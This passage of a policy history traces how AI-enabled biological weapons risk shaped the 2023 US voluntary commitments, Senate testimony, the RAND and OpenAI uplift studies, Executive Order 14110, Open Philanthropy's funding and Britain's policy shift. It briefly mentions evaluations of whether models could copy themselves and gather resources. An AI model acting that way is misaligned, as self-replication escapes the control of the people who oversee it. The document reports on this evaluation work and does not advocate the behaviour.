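- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as ways in which a model could "lower barriers to entry" for weapons
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities
- the effects of connecting models to other systems and tools
- the capacity of models to copy themselves
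- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

European legislators later reused much of this list in the AI Act.

The companies gave up little. Commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any already released, so GPT-4 and Claude 2 were exempt. The commitments carried no penalties and were to last until regulation replaced them. Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien of GovAI, a research organisation, pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not said how test results would affect a decision to release a model, or when it was acceptable to publish a model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and modify it. Eight more companies signed in September, when the White House (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action". The item on biological risks was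 unchanged, but the White House now told companies to consider the listed risks "where relevant" to what a model could do.

The administration said it had consulted 20 countries on the commitments, including Britain and four EU member states. It did not list the European Commission, which had drafted the AI Act.

Biology was missing from the May readout and came first in the July list. The public record doesn't fully explain the change, but Anthropic partly explained it five days after the announcement. In *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), the company wrote that it had been "pleased to advocate for and join in" the commitments and that it was briefing the government on its findings.

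### Amodei's testimony

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) divides the risks of AI into short-term ones such as bias and misinformation, medium-term ones that he expected within two or three years, and long-term ones such as losing control of autonomous systems. He wanted the senators to focus on the medium-term risks, above all those involving biology.

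Anthropic had spent six months studying AI's biological risks with biosecurity experts. Amodei said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people can't get from Google or textbooks. He said current models could fill in some of those steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He thought there was a substantial risk that, without safeguards, models would be able to fill in all of them in two to three years. The company had recently briefed several US officials and private research institutes, and he said all of them found the results disquieting.

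Amodei based the forecast on extrapolation. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing by a factor of two to five each year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that algorithms became twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these figures imply growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year. But they measure what goes into a model, and don't show how quickly it will learn to solve practical problems in virology or whether better answers can remove the remaining obstacles.

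More direct evidence came from Gryphon Scientific, a small biosecurity consultancy that Anthropic had approached to test its models. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), given to a Senate forum in December, describes the work. Gryphon had been working with AI developers since February. Its staff wrote several dozen questions covering every stage of a weapons project and asked each one at least ten times, because a chatbot's answers vary. The models answered almost all of them accurately at least some of the time. Gryphon then put more than a dozen questions, 10,000 times, to versions that simulated how the models had performed several months or a year earlier, and these did significantly worse. Casagrande thought he would probably have judged the risk to be low if he had run the study a year earlier.

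The senators took up the warning immediately. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chairman, had read the written testimony beforehand. In his opening remarks, he told the witnesses that a number of them had "put the timeline at two years" for the most severe biological dangers, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) reported that senators from both parties were alarmed.

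### Who chose the tests

OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before its public release, and during that time outsiders could test it only with the company's permission. A safety-trained public version does not show everything the model can do, so even after release outsiders could not repeat tests that the company had run on a less restricted version. Anthropic gave its experts a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools used on the public product. No government had built its own laboratory for such testing by early 2023, though in principle one could have, and Matheny told the Senate in March that the necessary expertise was concentrated in the private sector.

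The companies also decided which dangers to look for and whom to ask. OpenAI acknowledged that its way of finding testers probably favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". If a company hires biosecurity specialists and asks them about biological weapons, that risk will look better documented in its report than one for which it hired nobody, even if the company doesn't intend to mislead.

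The companies then decided what to publish. Anthropic described more than 150 hours of work by experts in a blog post that included no test questions or scores. It had a good reason to withhold them, since a detailed list of what a model gets right could help an attacker. But this meant that officials who received a private briefing knew more than any independent scientist who might have challenged it. Burden worried that companies testing their own products would be under pressure to "shove things under the rug". They could also be under pressure to publicise an alarming result, and outsiders could not check for either.

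In November, two days after the president signed his executive order on AI, Vice President Harris warned in a speech that "AI-formulated bioweapons" could endanger millions of lives. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) traced the idea through the two companies, RAND, an Oxford researcher and Gryphon. Casagrande told Semafor that the models were much more capable in science than he had expected. Anthropic declined to say more about what Gryphon had found.

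Semafor's reporter also found that AI researchers who wrote about the danger rarely mentioned the objections of people who study biological weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who had criticised the drug-discovery warning the year before, argued that each stage of a weapons project needs different specialists.

### The first controlled studies

Anthropic claimed in its July post that unrestricted models could speed up an attacker "relative to solely having internet access", but listed measuring that speed-up as future work. In December Casagrande called the lack of a sufficiently large comparison a major shortcoming. Two studies appeared the next month, one from RAND (2024) and one in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024).

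| | RAND | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 45, in 15 teams of three | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, working alone |
| Task | Plan an attack on paper, in one of four scenarios | Answer five research questions, one for each stage from idea to release |
| AI group | Internet plus a chatbot available in summer 2023 | Internet plus GPT-4; the biologists had a version that did not refuse |
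| Comparison group | Internet only | Internet only |
| Scoring | Experts rated the plans | Experts scored answers out of 10 without knowing who had used AI |
| Result | No measurable change in risk | Accuracy up 0.88 points for biologists and 0.25 for students, neither statistically significant |
| Gryphon's part | Collaborated on the study | Wrote the tasks and did the scoring |

Neither study rules out that the chatbots helped. OpenAI had about 25 people on each side of each comparison. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least 0.8 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered large. OpenAI acknowledged this problem and interpreted its results as a sign that GPT-4 might help experts somewhat. Participants also had only five hours and could not use the model with browsing or other tools. However, dangerous information was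 easier to find on the ordinary internet than OpenAI had anticipated, which leaves less for a chatbot to add but is itself worrying.

RAND's sample was even smaller when counted in teams rather than people. Its researchers concluded, according to RAND's summary, that existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. Matthew Walsh, also writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought in March 2024 that RAND's publicity had claimed too much, because the study had tested only the ability to write a plan (Walsh 2024). Casagrande had told senators the previous December that in the same experiment, teams with a chatbot planned the operational side of an attack significantly better. He called that finding preliminary, and RAND's final report did not support it.

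When OpenAI explained in January 2024 why it had run the study, it cited the White House to show that policymakers took the risk seriously. The White House had adopted the concern after hearing from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, so OpenAI was citing the government for a danger that AI companies had helped bring to the government's attention.

Academic critics went further at the end of that year. Peppin and colleagues argued that the studies' threat models, the assumed paths from a chatbot to an attack, were as much a problem as their small samples. After finding information, an attacker must still get materials, make and test a live agent, and spread it. They found no study connecting better access to information with success at these later steps, and they cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and materials. They also noted that Gryphon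 had taken part in three of the four studies they tabulated, so results that looked independent shared the same experts. However, the lack of evidence about the later steps weakens the case for confident reassurance as well as the case for alarm.

More recently, Anthropic found in a small controlled study that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave novices some uplift, although even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. OpenAI warned that its next models could significantly increase biological risk (Fortune, 2025). By September 2026, technology firms were "scrambling" to reduce it, according to Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026). Amodei's forecast has proved partly right. Models now help novices a great deal with computer-based work, but the trial of physical laboratory work found no significant benefit.

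### Did the warnings serve the companies?

At the July hearing Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, reportedly a $300 million investment for at least 10% of the company. Hawley's own nightmare was that two or three corporations would control AI. Critics who see warnings like Amodei's as advertising or distraction start from similar suspicions, though Hawley did not accuse him of exaggerating.

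A warning can also hurt competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI kept the weights of their best models private, while Meta published some of its own. In its July post, Anthropic warned that attackers could adapt openly available models, and Semafor found that people repeatedly cited bioweapons as a reason for caution about open release. A rule against publishing weights would have barely affected Anthropic but forced Meta to change its strategy. Meta still signed the July commitments, but they only required companies to protect unreleased weights and let each company decide what to release.

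The companies' defenders can point out that Amodei asked Congress to make every new model pass safety tests before release. He told senators that this could slow AI development substantially, which "may be a necessary outcome". That would be an odd request if his only aim were to sell more AI. OpenAI's decision to publish a study with a weak result is also hard to reconcile with a campaign to frighten people, though Semafor later raised the possibility that OpenAI was downplaying the risk. Since companies can be accused of self-interest whether their results are alarming or reassuring, the accusation needs other evidence, such as internal documents, and little of that is public.

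The offer to accept regulation is good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would have been unlikely to make it. But an insincere company could have made it too, since Congress might never have acted, and it did not pass such a law that year. Compulsory testing would also have been easier for Anthropic, which was already building a team for it, than for a small newcomer. The July commitments are even weaker evidence, since Blumenthal called them "unspecific and unenforceable" while thanking the companies for making them. The remark about a slowdown is harder to attribute to self-interest. On balance, the testimony looks like a sincere belief that also suited the company's market position, which is fairly common in lobbying. Heads of rival firms have continued to raise the subject. Fortune's *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (2026) describes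 a joint warning to Congress in June 2026.

Anthropic openly gave another reason to talk about biology. Amodei told the senators that long-term risks were too abstract to make policy about, and that it might be best to approach them through nearer risks "that serve as practice for them". Anthropic added in its post that national security was an area "that governments are naturally familiar with". So the company chose its subject partly with its audience in mind. Officials already had offices and categories for biological weapons but none for software that escapes human control. Institutional readiness is therefore part of the explanation, even though the biodefence offices do not seem to have started the focus on biology.

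### The hoop test

The company proximity explanation passes its hoop test, because the companies spoke first. OpenAI reported on biological risk in March and Altman raised it in May, while the first White House text on AI to give it a leading place came in July. Anthropic also briefed officials privately, although the dates are not public. The evidence that policymakers relied on these warnings is more mixed. Blumenthal referred directly to the witnesses' timeline, but the White House gave no source for ranking biosecurity so high.

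Passing this test supports the explanation only slightly. The developer of a new model will usually be the first to describe its dangers, whatever later leads governments to act, so the likelihood ratio is barely above 1.

The content of the July list is better evidence of where its drafters got their view of the risks. All five subjects had a counterpart in OpenAI's document of four months earlier. OpenAI had discussed how GPT-4 might interact with other systems, and had brought in a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. Biodefence staff would probably have had little reason to ask for a test of self-copying. The biological item is about lowering barriers for newcomers, which was OpenAI's and Anthropic's worry, and does not mention the super-pathogens Matheny had warned about. The drafters therefore probably worked from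 the companies' account of the risks, or from that of AI safety researchers close to the companies.

Those two possibilities are hard to separate, and the second leaves room for funded advocacy. Amodei cited Matheny's March testimony in support of his own, so ideas were moving in both directions between policy experts and companies. On 29 November, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) brought together 51 people, including staff from six AI companies, the National Security Council, five federal departments, RAND and Gryphon. Officials from the British Cabinet Office joined remotely. After that meeting, agreement between any two of these groups is weak evidence of which influenced the other.

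Access to the companies did not persuade every official body either. Peppin and colleagues quote the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up to advise it. In January 2024, three months after the executive order, the commission concluded that language models did not yet significantly increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon, because they offered only what was already on the internet.

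## The biological provisions of the US executive order of October 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, a little over three months after the first AI companies made their voluntary commitments. Nearly all its biological provisions are in section 4, which assigned tasks to four departments and the White House science office. Most of the order's 36 pages concern other matters, such as immigration, competition, civil rights and the government's own use of AI. The biological provisions applied until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

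The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gives the agencies and deadlines below. The last column shows what each provision built on.

| Requirement | Who had to act | Deadline | Earlier policy it extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers of very large models, including any tests for help with biological weapons | Commerce | 90 days | The July 2023 commitments |
| The same reports for smaller models trained mainly on biological sequences | Commerce | 90 days | No known precedent |
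| Benchmarks for harmful capabilities, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as the examples | The standards agency NIST, part of Commerce | 270 days | NIST's voluntary guidance on AI risk |
| Tools to test models for nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats | Energy | 270 days | The department's existing tools, where possible |
| A report on whether AI could help people make CBRN weapons | Homeland Security | 180 days | None named |
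| A study of AI and biosecurity | Defense, through the National Academies | Contract within 120 days | National Academies reports of 2004 and 2018 |
| A framework for gene synthesis screening | White House science office | 180 days | Health department guidance of 2010; biodefence plan of 2022 |
| A condition that federally funded researchers buy only from sellers who follow the framework | Every agency that funds life sciences | 180 days after the framework | The same guidance, until then voluntary |

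### Reports on large models

The reporting rule was the part that put duties on AI developers. The administration based it on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilising industry, so it did not need a new act of Congress. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, how they protected their models' weights, and what their red-team tests had found. The rule did not require them to run any particular test or to ask permission before releasing a model.

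Until NIST wrote the testing guidance the order called for, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication. These are the first four of the five subjects in the July commitments, in the same order. The drafters left out the fifth, societal risks such as bias, and narrowed the first from biological, chemical and radiological risks to biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors. The July list closely followed OpenAI's account of GPT-4, and its adoption as a legal duty with few changes is further evidence that the companies, or people close to them, supplied the categories.

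Commerce also had to decide which models the rule covered. Until it did, the rule applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). According to Alstott's (2023) Senate testimony for RAND that September, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, this was several times more than any existing system had used, so the rule probably covered no model then on the market. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report them too. At its theoretical top speed, such a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to reach the general threshold and less than 17 minutes to reach the biological one.

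The lower limit is the order's most distinctive provision on biology. Design tools usually need far less computing than chatbots, so a single limit set for chatbots would have missed them. The July commitments contain nothing similar, and the companies had mostly warned about chatbots, so the drafters were probably also listening to biosecurity specialists, inside or outside government. The provision fits awkwardly with the rest of the rule and looks like an addition to a text written for chatbots. The order defines the models of concern as having at least tens of billions of parameters and being useful for many kinds of task, and few protein or DNA models met that description in 2023.

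### The studies

The order required the Defense Department to commission the National Academies to study how AI could increase biosecurity risks, how it could reduce them, and how to handle government data that might be used to train dangerous models. The government data mattered because, according to *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, a guide by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the government owns or pays for many of the databases on which biological tools depend. A separate provision required agencies to check their public data for anything that could help people make CBRN weapons.

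The Academies' 2018 report on biodefence and synthetic biology had already ranked new techniques by level of concern. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (2024) proposed that the new study update those rankings, since nobody had the data to calculate how much AI changed the probability of an attack. It also suggested that the study focus on the later, physical stages of an attack, where most of the difficulty lies.

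The Defense study's recipients included the pandemic preparedness office that Congress had created at the end of 2022. Homeland Security had to consult private AI laboratories and outside evaluators before reporting to the president. Because it used both the biodefence system and the companies, the order is hard to account for with either explanation alone.

### Gene synthesis screening

Since 2010, the health department had asked companies that sell made-to-order DNA to screen their orders. It published revised guidance in October 2023, about two weeks before Biden signed the executive order.

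The executive order used federal research funding to encourage sellers of synthetic nucleic acids to screen purchases. The White House science office had 180 days to write a screening framework, "incorporating, as appropriate, existing United States Government guidance". Agencies that fund life-science research then had to require grant recipients to buy from sellers that followed the framework. Sellers could still refuse to screen, but they would lose customers who were spending federal research money. A private company using its own funds could still buy from any seller. NIST was to work with the industry on technical standards, and Homeland Security was to develop ways of testing whether the screening worked. The science office published the framework at the end of April 2024 and gave researchers about a year before the funding condition applied.

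Very little of this provision depends on AI. The executive order's stated justification is that AI could substantially increase the risk of misuse, but a seller would check a purchase in the same way whether or not the customer had used a chatbot. Institutional readiness explains this provision better than it explains anything else in the executive order.

### Open Philanthropy's money in Washington

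The case for funded advocacy begins with Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, before the order. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion. CSET, which Matheny had founded, received grants of $55 million before its 2019 launch and $42 million in 2021, which supplied almost all of its budget.

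Open Philanthropy also set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for a fellowship that became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in government offices and think tanks. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, allows non-profits to cover the salaries of such fellows. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

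Open Philanthropy listed 15 fellows in the first class, ten working on AI and five on biosecurity. Of the 15, ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate. Two of the biosecurity fellows went into government, one to the Defense Department's policy office and the other to a health department unit that coordinates emergency response. By autumn 2023, Politico found Horizon fellows working for the three senators who worked most closely with the majority leader on AI, and for Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows were also at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

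The congressional placements received most of the press coverage, but they are weak evidence of influence on this order because Congress did not write it. Fellows in the executive branch were better placed to influence it, though nobody has shown that any of them worked on the biological provisions. The first class of fellows started in 2022 on terms of six or twelve months, so some may have left before the drafting began.

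RAND's part is better documented. Matheny held senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022, and Alstott also worked there before he joined RAND. In April 2023 Alstott circulated a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI, which he claimed to have shared with about 40 congressional staff. On 19 September he testified to a Senate subcommittee that existing models could help non-state actors carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-136* (2023) lists three witnesses, including one each from RAND and CSET. In October, about a week before Biden signed the order, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" a key executive action expected from the White House.

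In a second article that December, Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Senator Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited both accounts in a letter to Matheny nine months later.

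### Did the order contain all six of RAND's recommendations?

Cruz sent the letter on 13 September 2024. It mainly accused the administration of wanting to use AI rules to restrict speech, and it wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI. Cruz put Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants to RAND at $16 million, while Politico had reported more than $15 million. Both figures appear to be rounded from $15.5 million. He also claimed that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in Alstott's testimony.

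| Alstott's recommendation | Closest provision in the order | Match | Already policy or promised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters must report them, secure them and know who is running very large jobs | Owners report clusters; cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models | Partial | A January 2021 order dealt with checks on foreign cloud customers; cluster reports were new |
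| Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations must guard them against theft | Developers report what protection they have | Partial: same threshold, weaker duty | Companies promised in July to protect unreleased weights |
| Independent assessors examine these models before, during and after training, and unsafe ones can be held back | Developers report the results of their own tests | Slight | Companies promised some outside testing in July |
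| A safe harbour lets companies and agencies share safety problems | None in section 4 | None | Companies promised in July to share information, without legal protection |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA and of machines that make it must check their customers | The framework includes customer checks, enforced through research grants | Partial | Voluntary federal guidance |
| Sellers must screen fragments above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, and government supports a universal screening system | The framework and NIST's standards; the order sets no length | Partial | Voluntary federal guidance |

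Cruz's claim is therefore wrong as he worded it. The order omits two of Alstott's recommendations: the safe harbour and the most ambitious proposal, which would have let the government stop an unsafe model. The other four have recognisable counterparts in the order, but each is weaker, usually because the order calls for a report or attaches a condition to a grant where Alstott wanted a general requirement.

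Much of the overlap also has an older source. The rule on cloud customers extended an order that President Trump had signed on his last full day in office in 2021, whose stated purpose was to stop foreign hackers. Sella Nevo, who ran RAND's centre on biological threats, told VentureBeat that the provisions on model weights were already in the voluntary commitments. The figure of 50 also appeared outside RAND's work, in the health department's revised guidance, which gave sellers until October 2026 to start screening fragments that short.

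The closest match is the number 10²⁶. Two sets of drafters could have chosen it separately, since it is a round figure just above the computation used to train the largest models of the time, but the match is easier to explain if RAND's staff helped to write the provision. Even there, their influence had limits. Alstott suggested that clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips should count as large, but the order's limit works out at about 100,000 chips, assuming each performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly right for 2023.

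RAND's influence is therefore clearest in the rules about computing power. Most of what Alstott recommended on biology was already voluntary government policy. The most original biological provision, the lower computing threshold for biological models, does not appear in his testimony, though it could have been in RAND's drafts. The earlier policy is not fully independent evidence either, because Matheny and Alstott were in the White House while officials prepared the 2022 biodefence plan.

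### Replies to the charge of bought influence

RAND told Politico that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis. Nevo complained to VentureBeat of a "conspiratorial tone" in the reporting, since RAND has advised policymakers for decades. He said that neither he nor his centre, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund, had been directly involved in the order or known about it. He added that their work might have indirectly influenced parts of it. RAND's publications give some support to its claim of independence. In January 2024, four months after Alstott's alarming testimony, it published the trial in which chatbots made no measurable difference to attack plans. RAND would probably not have published that result if it produced only what its donor wanted to hear.

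Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, said that the fellowship does not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI, or direct fellows to particular offices. The Washington Examiner counted nine placements with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and noted that some fellows had published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI. But according to a 2022 document about the programme, it would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also valued ideological diversity. Open Philanthropy had invited applications from people interested in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology, and said congressional fellows would help with "drafting legislation". Such a programme can have an effect without changing anyone's mind, because it decides who gets the chance to apply for the work.

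Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said that it had never played an active part in screening, training or placing fellows. Even before Horizon was independent, he said, its future founders had run the programme as consultants. He added that many of Open Philanthropy's grantees did not share its worries about catastrophe, and denied that money motivated its funders. Critics doubted this because of the donors' links with AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Matheny joined the trust that helps to choose Anthropic's board in September 2023. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench the leading companies. Levine replied that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden those companies most and help smaller rivals. The dispute over licensing matters less for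 the executive order than for Congress, because the order created no licences.

Matheny used the same 1970 law to bring Ben Buchanan from the think tank CSET into the White House to work on AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Georgetown kept paying his salary but the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Taxpayers therefore paid for his White House work, although a donor had paid for almost all of CSET. Buchanan said that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He pointed out that President Trump had hired AI experts under the same law.

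The Washington Examiner article also makes the general objection that donors often support people who already agree with them. If so, a match between a grantee's advice and a donor's views is weak evidence that the money changed anyone's opinion. The grant may still matter, because it gives someone who already held the view a salary, colleagues and time to write to officials.

### How a community of experts grows

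Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied this process from the experts' side. They asked how people who worry about catastrophic AI risk keep their community going, and examined four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists, had merged into one epistemic community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Effective altruism, a movement that Open Philanthropy is close to, tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Ahmed and colleagues argued that the community would continue to have a say in debates about AI because its members had spread through companies, universities and policy organisations.

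Shazeda Ahmed said in an interview (Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*) that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to the field. Some computer science professors accepted his foundation's money to free themselves from teaching and saw it as an ordinary grant. His exchange went bankrupt that November and the foundation closed. Ahmed had wondered whether the community would dissolve within a year, but in 2024 she found it was "bigger than ever". This is a poor test of what happens when funding stops, because Open Philanthropy continued its funding.

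The study helps explain why people in different organisations gave officials similar advice. It does not trace the origin of any clause in the order, and it is not about biological risk. It also covers only one community, so it cannot show that rival groups had less effect on policy. One of those groups clearly had some effect. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who dismissed the catastrophic scenarios as "speculative science fiction", had helped write the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the order cites among the steps it builds on.

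### Concern, staff and policy instruments

Money could have created the concern about AI and biology, supplied people to work on it, or influenced which remedy the government chose. The evidence for these effects differs a good deal.

The timing of the 2023 grants counts against the first explanation. Matheny warned senators about AI and bioweapons in March and on 19 April, before the biosecurity grant in May, and OpenAI had published its own findings in March. Earlier funding is harder to dismiss, since Open Philanthropy had supported Sandbrink's doctorate and CSET for years by then. But the health department was worried about synthetic DNA in 2010, and a congressional commission was worried about AI and pathogens in 2021, so the money seems at most to have increased a concern that others shared. The funding also did not push other subjects out of the order, which has long passages on discrimination,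 workers and privacy. Raji feared that distant dangers would displace present ones, and this did happen in one part of the order, the list of test results that companies had to report.

The case for the second effect is much stronger, and the two sides hardly dispute it. Zwetsloot said that government offices should have their own permanent experts and that he hoped fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary. Washington was short of people who understood AI, and one donor paid for a large share of those available. Other programmes, such as TechCongress, also place technical fellows, so some of the positions would have been filled anyway, perhaps by people with different priorities. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* reported that autumn that Open Philanthropy was funding another new group, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which wanted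 to reduce risks from the most advanced systems.

The order's remedies are mixed evidence for the funding explanation. Screening came from existing policy, and the topics for testing came from the July commitments. RAND probably had some influence on the 10²⁶ threshold, but the order left out licensing, which Alstott and Matheny both wanted. That omission is only weak evidence against the funding explanation, because a president can't easily set up a licensing system without Congress.

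A drafting record would be most useful for explaining the lower limit for biological models. Cruz gave RAND two weeks to explain its role in detail and to name everyone who had worked on the order. If RAND's drafts contained that limit, they would be nearly conclusive evidence that funded advocacy shaped the biological provisions themselves, but the drafts do not appear to have become public.

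## Britain's change of course between March and November 2023

In March 2023 the British government thought it too early to regulate large AI models and mentioned biological risk only as an example of a remote danger. By early November it had a taskforce preparing to test those models and had announced a permanent institute to continue the work. It had also persuaded 27 other countries and the EU to sign a declaration that singled out biotechnology.

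| Date in 2023 | Event | Place of biology |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March | White paper on AI regulation | One clause, beside the existential risks of AI |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic | Absent from the official list of risks discussed |
| 12 June | Biological Security Strategy | The whole subject, with AI as one of several technologies that raise the risk |
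| 7 September | First progress report of the AI taskforce | One of two named threats, after cybersecurity |
| Late September | Published scope of the summit | First example of deliberate misuse |
| 1–2 November | Bletchley Declaration | An area of special concern, after cybersecurity |

### One clause in March

The UK Government's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), appeared two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Ministers planned no new law at first. Existing regulators would apply five general principles to the uses of AI in their own sectors. The paper illustrated the risks with six hypothetical cases, none of which involved biology. They included deepfake pornography, a biased credit check and phishing by unskilled hackers.

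Biology appears much later in the white paper, in a passage about a proposed central unit for risks that no single regulator covers. The unit would also monitor unlikely but severe dangers, with two examples given, existential risks from artificial general intelligence and "AI biosecurity risks". So someone involved in the white paper had connected AI with biosecurity two months before Sunak met the company heads. They had probably done so before reading OpenAI's account of GPT-4, because a white paper usually spends weeks in clearance between departments.

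The choice of examples suggests that the idea may have come from researchers who study existential risk, meaning threats to the survival of humanity. They commonly rank advanced AI and engineered pandemics as the two worst such threats, whereas a biodefence official would more naturally have put AI next to DNA synthesis or laboratory accidents. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published a response in which one researcher quoted the clause with approval and looked forward to advising the government on it. However, no public drafting record shows who wrote the clause.

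The British government had already shown some interest in extreme risks before 2023. Its National AI Strategy of September 2021 discussed them in three paragraphs on the last page of a 62-page document, according to Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023), a polemic that considered this about the right amount of attention.

### May and June

In April the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, describes the taskforce's purpose as mainly economic. Ministers wanted Britain to have "sovereign capabilities" in the technology, although they also spoke of setting a global standard for safety.

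Sunak met Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic on 24 May. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to the official readout quoted in *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. National security could include biological weapons, but the list does not name them. Hassabis also briefed Sunak that year on whether AI threatened human existence, according to the New Statesman (2026). According to Ritchie and colleagues, the three executives argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. Sunak announced such a summit two weeks after the 24 May meeting.

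Others were also pressing him. In March an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and MPs and peers had complained that the white paper was already out of date. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. All three executives signed it. In 2018 a House of Lords committee had already proposed a summit on the ethical use of AI.

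On 12 June Sunak said at London Tech Week that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". The three companies promised the government early access to their models. Within a week Sunak had put Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, in charge of the taskforce. Hogarth had signed the pause letter and had written that spring that people were "not powerless to slow down this race". The taskforce kept its £100 million budget, but its main job was now safety.

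### AI in the Biological Security Strategy

The Cabinet Office published its new biological strategy on the same day as Sunak's speech, but the two seem to have had little to do with each other.

The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023) is mostly about pandemics, antibiotic resistance, animal and plant disease, and deliberate attack. It is generally enthusiastic about AI. It gives a full page to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and notes that the company consulted more than 30 experts on its benefits and risks before releasing it. It also counts 18 drugs from AI-based companies in clinical trials, a figure taken from an annual report on the AI industry co-written by Hogarth, who took over the taskforce six days after the strategy was published.

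The chapter on prevention warns that more people can now do high-risk research cheaply and that somebody could misuse DNA synthesis to build new pathogens. It adds that robotics, machine learning and AI have together made it possible to automate biology, which creates "new cyberbiosecurity risk". Cyberbiosecurity concerns the computers and data on which modern laboratories depend. The papers cited for this point date from 2018 and 2019, and the passage does not mention amateurs asking a chatbot for help, which was what worried OpenAI and Anthropic.

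The practical commitments were more substantial. They included:

- a lead minister who would report to Parliament every year
- a coordination unit in the Cabinet Office
- a "Biothreats Radar" to bring together data on emerging threats
- a council through which officials could agree security measures with the biotechnology industry

The government was tentative about gene synthesis screening, saying measures "could include" incentives to check DNA orders and customers, and requirements for people who sell or operate desktop DNA synthesisers.

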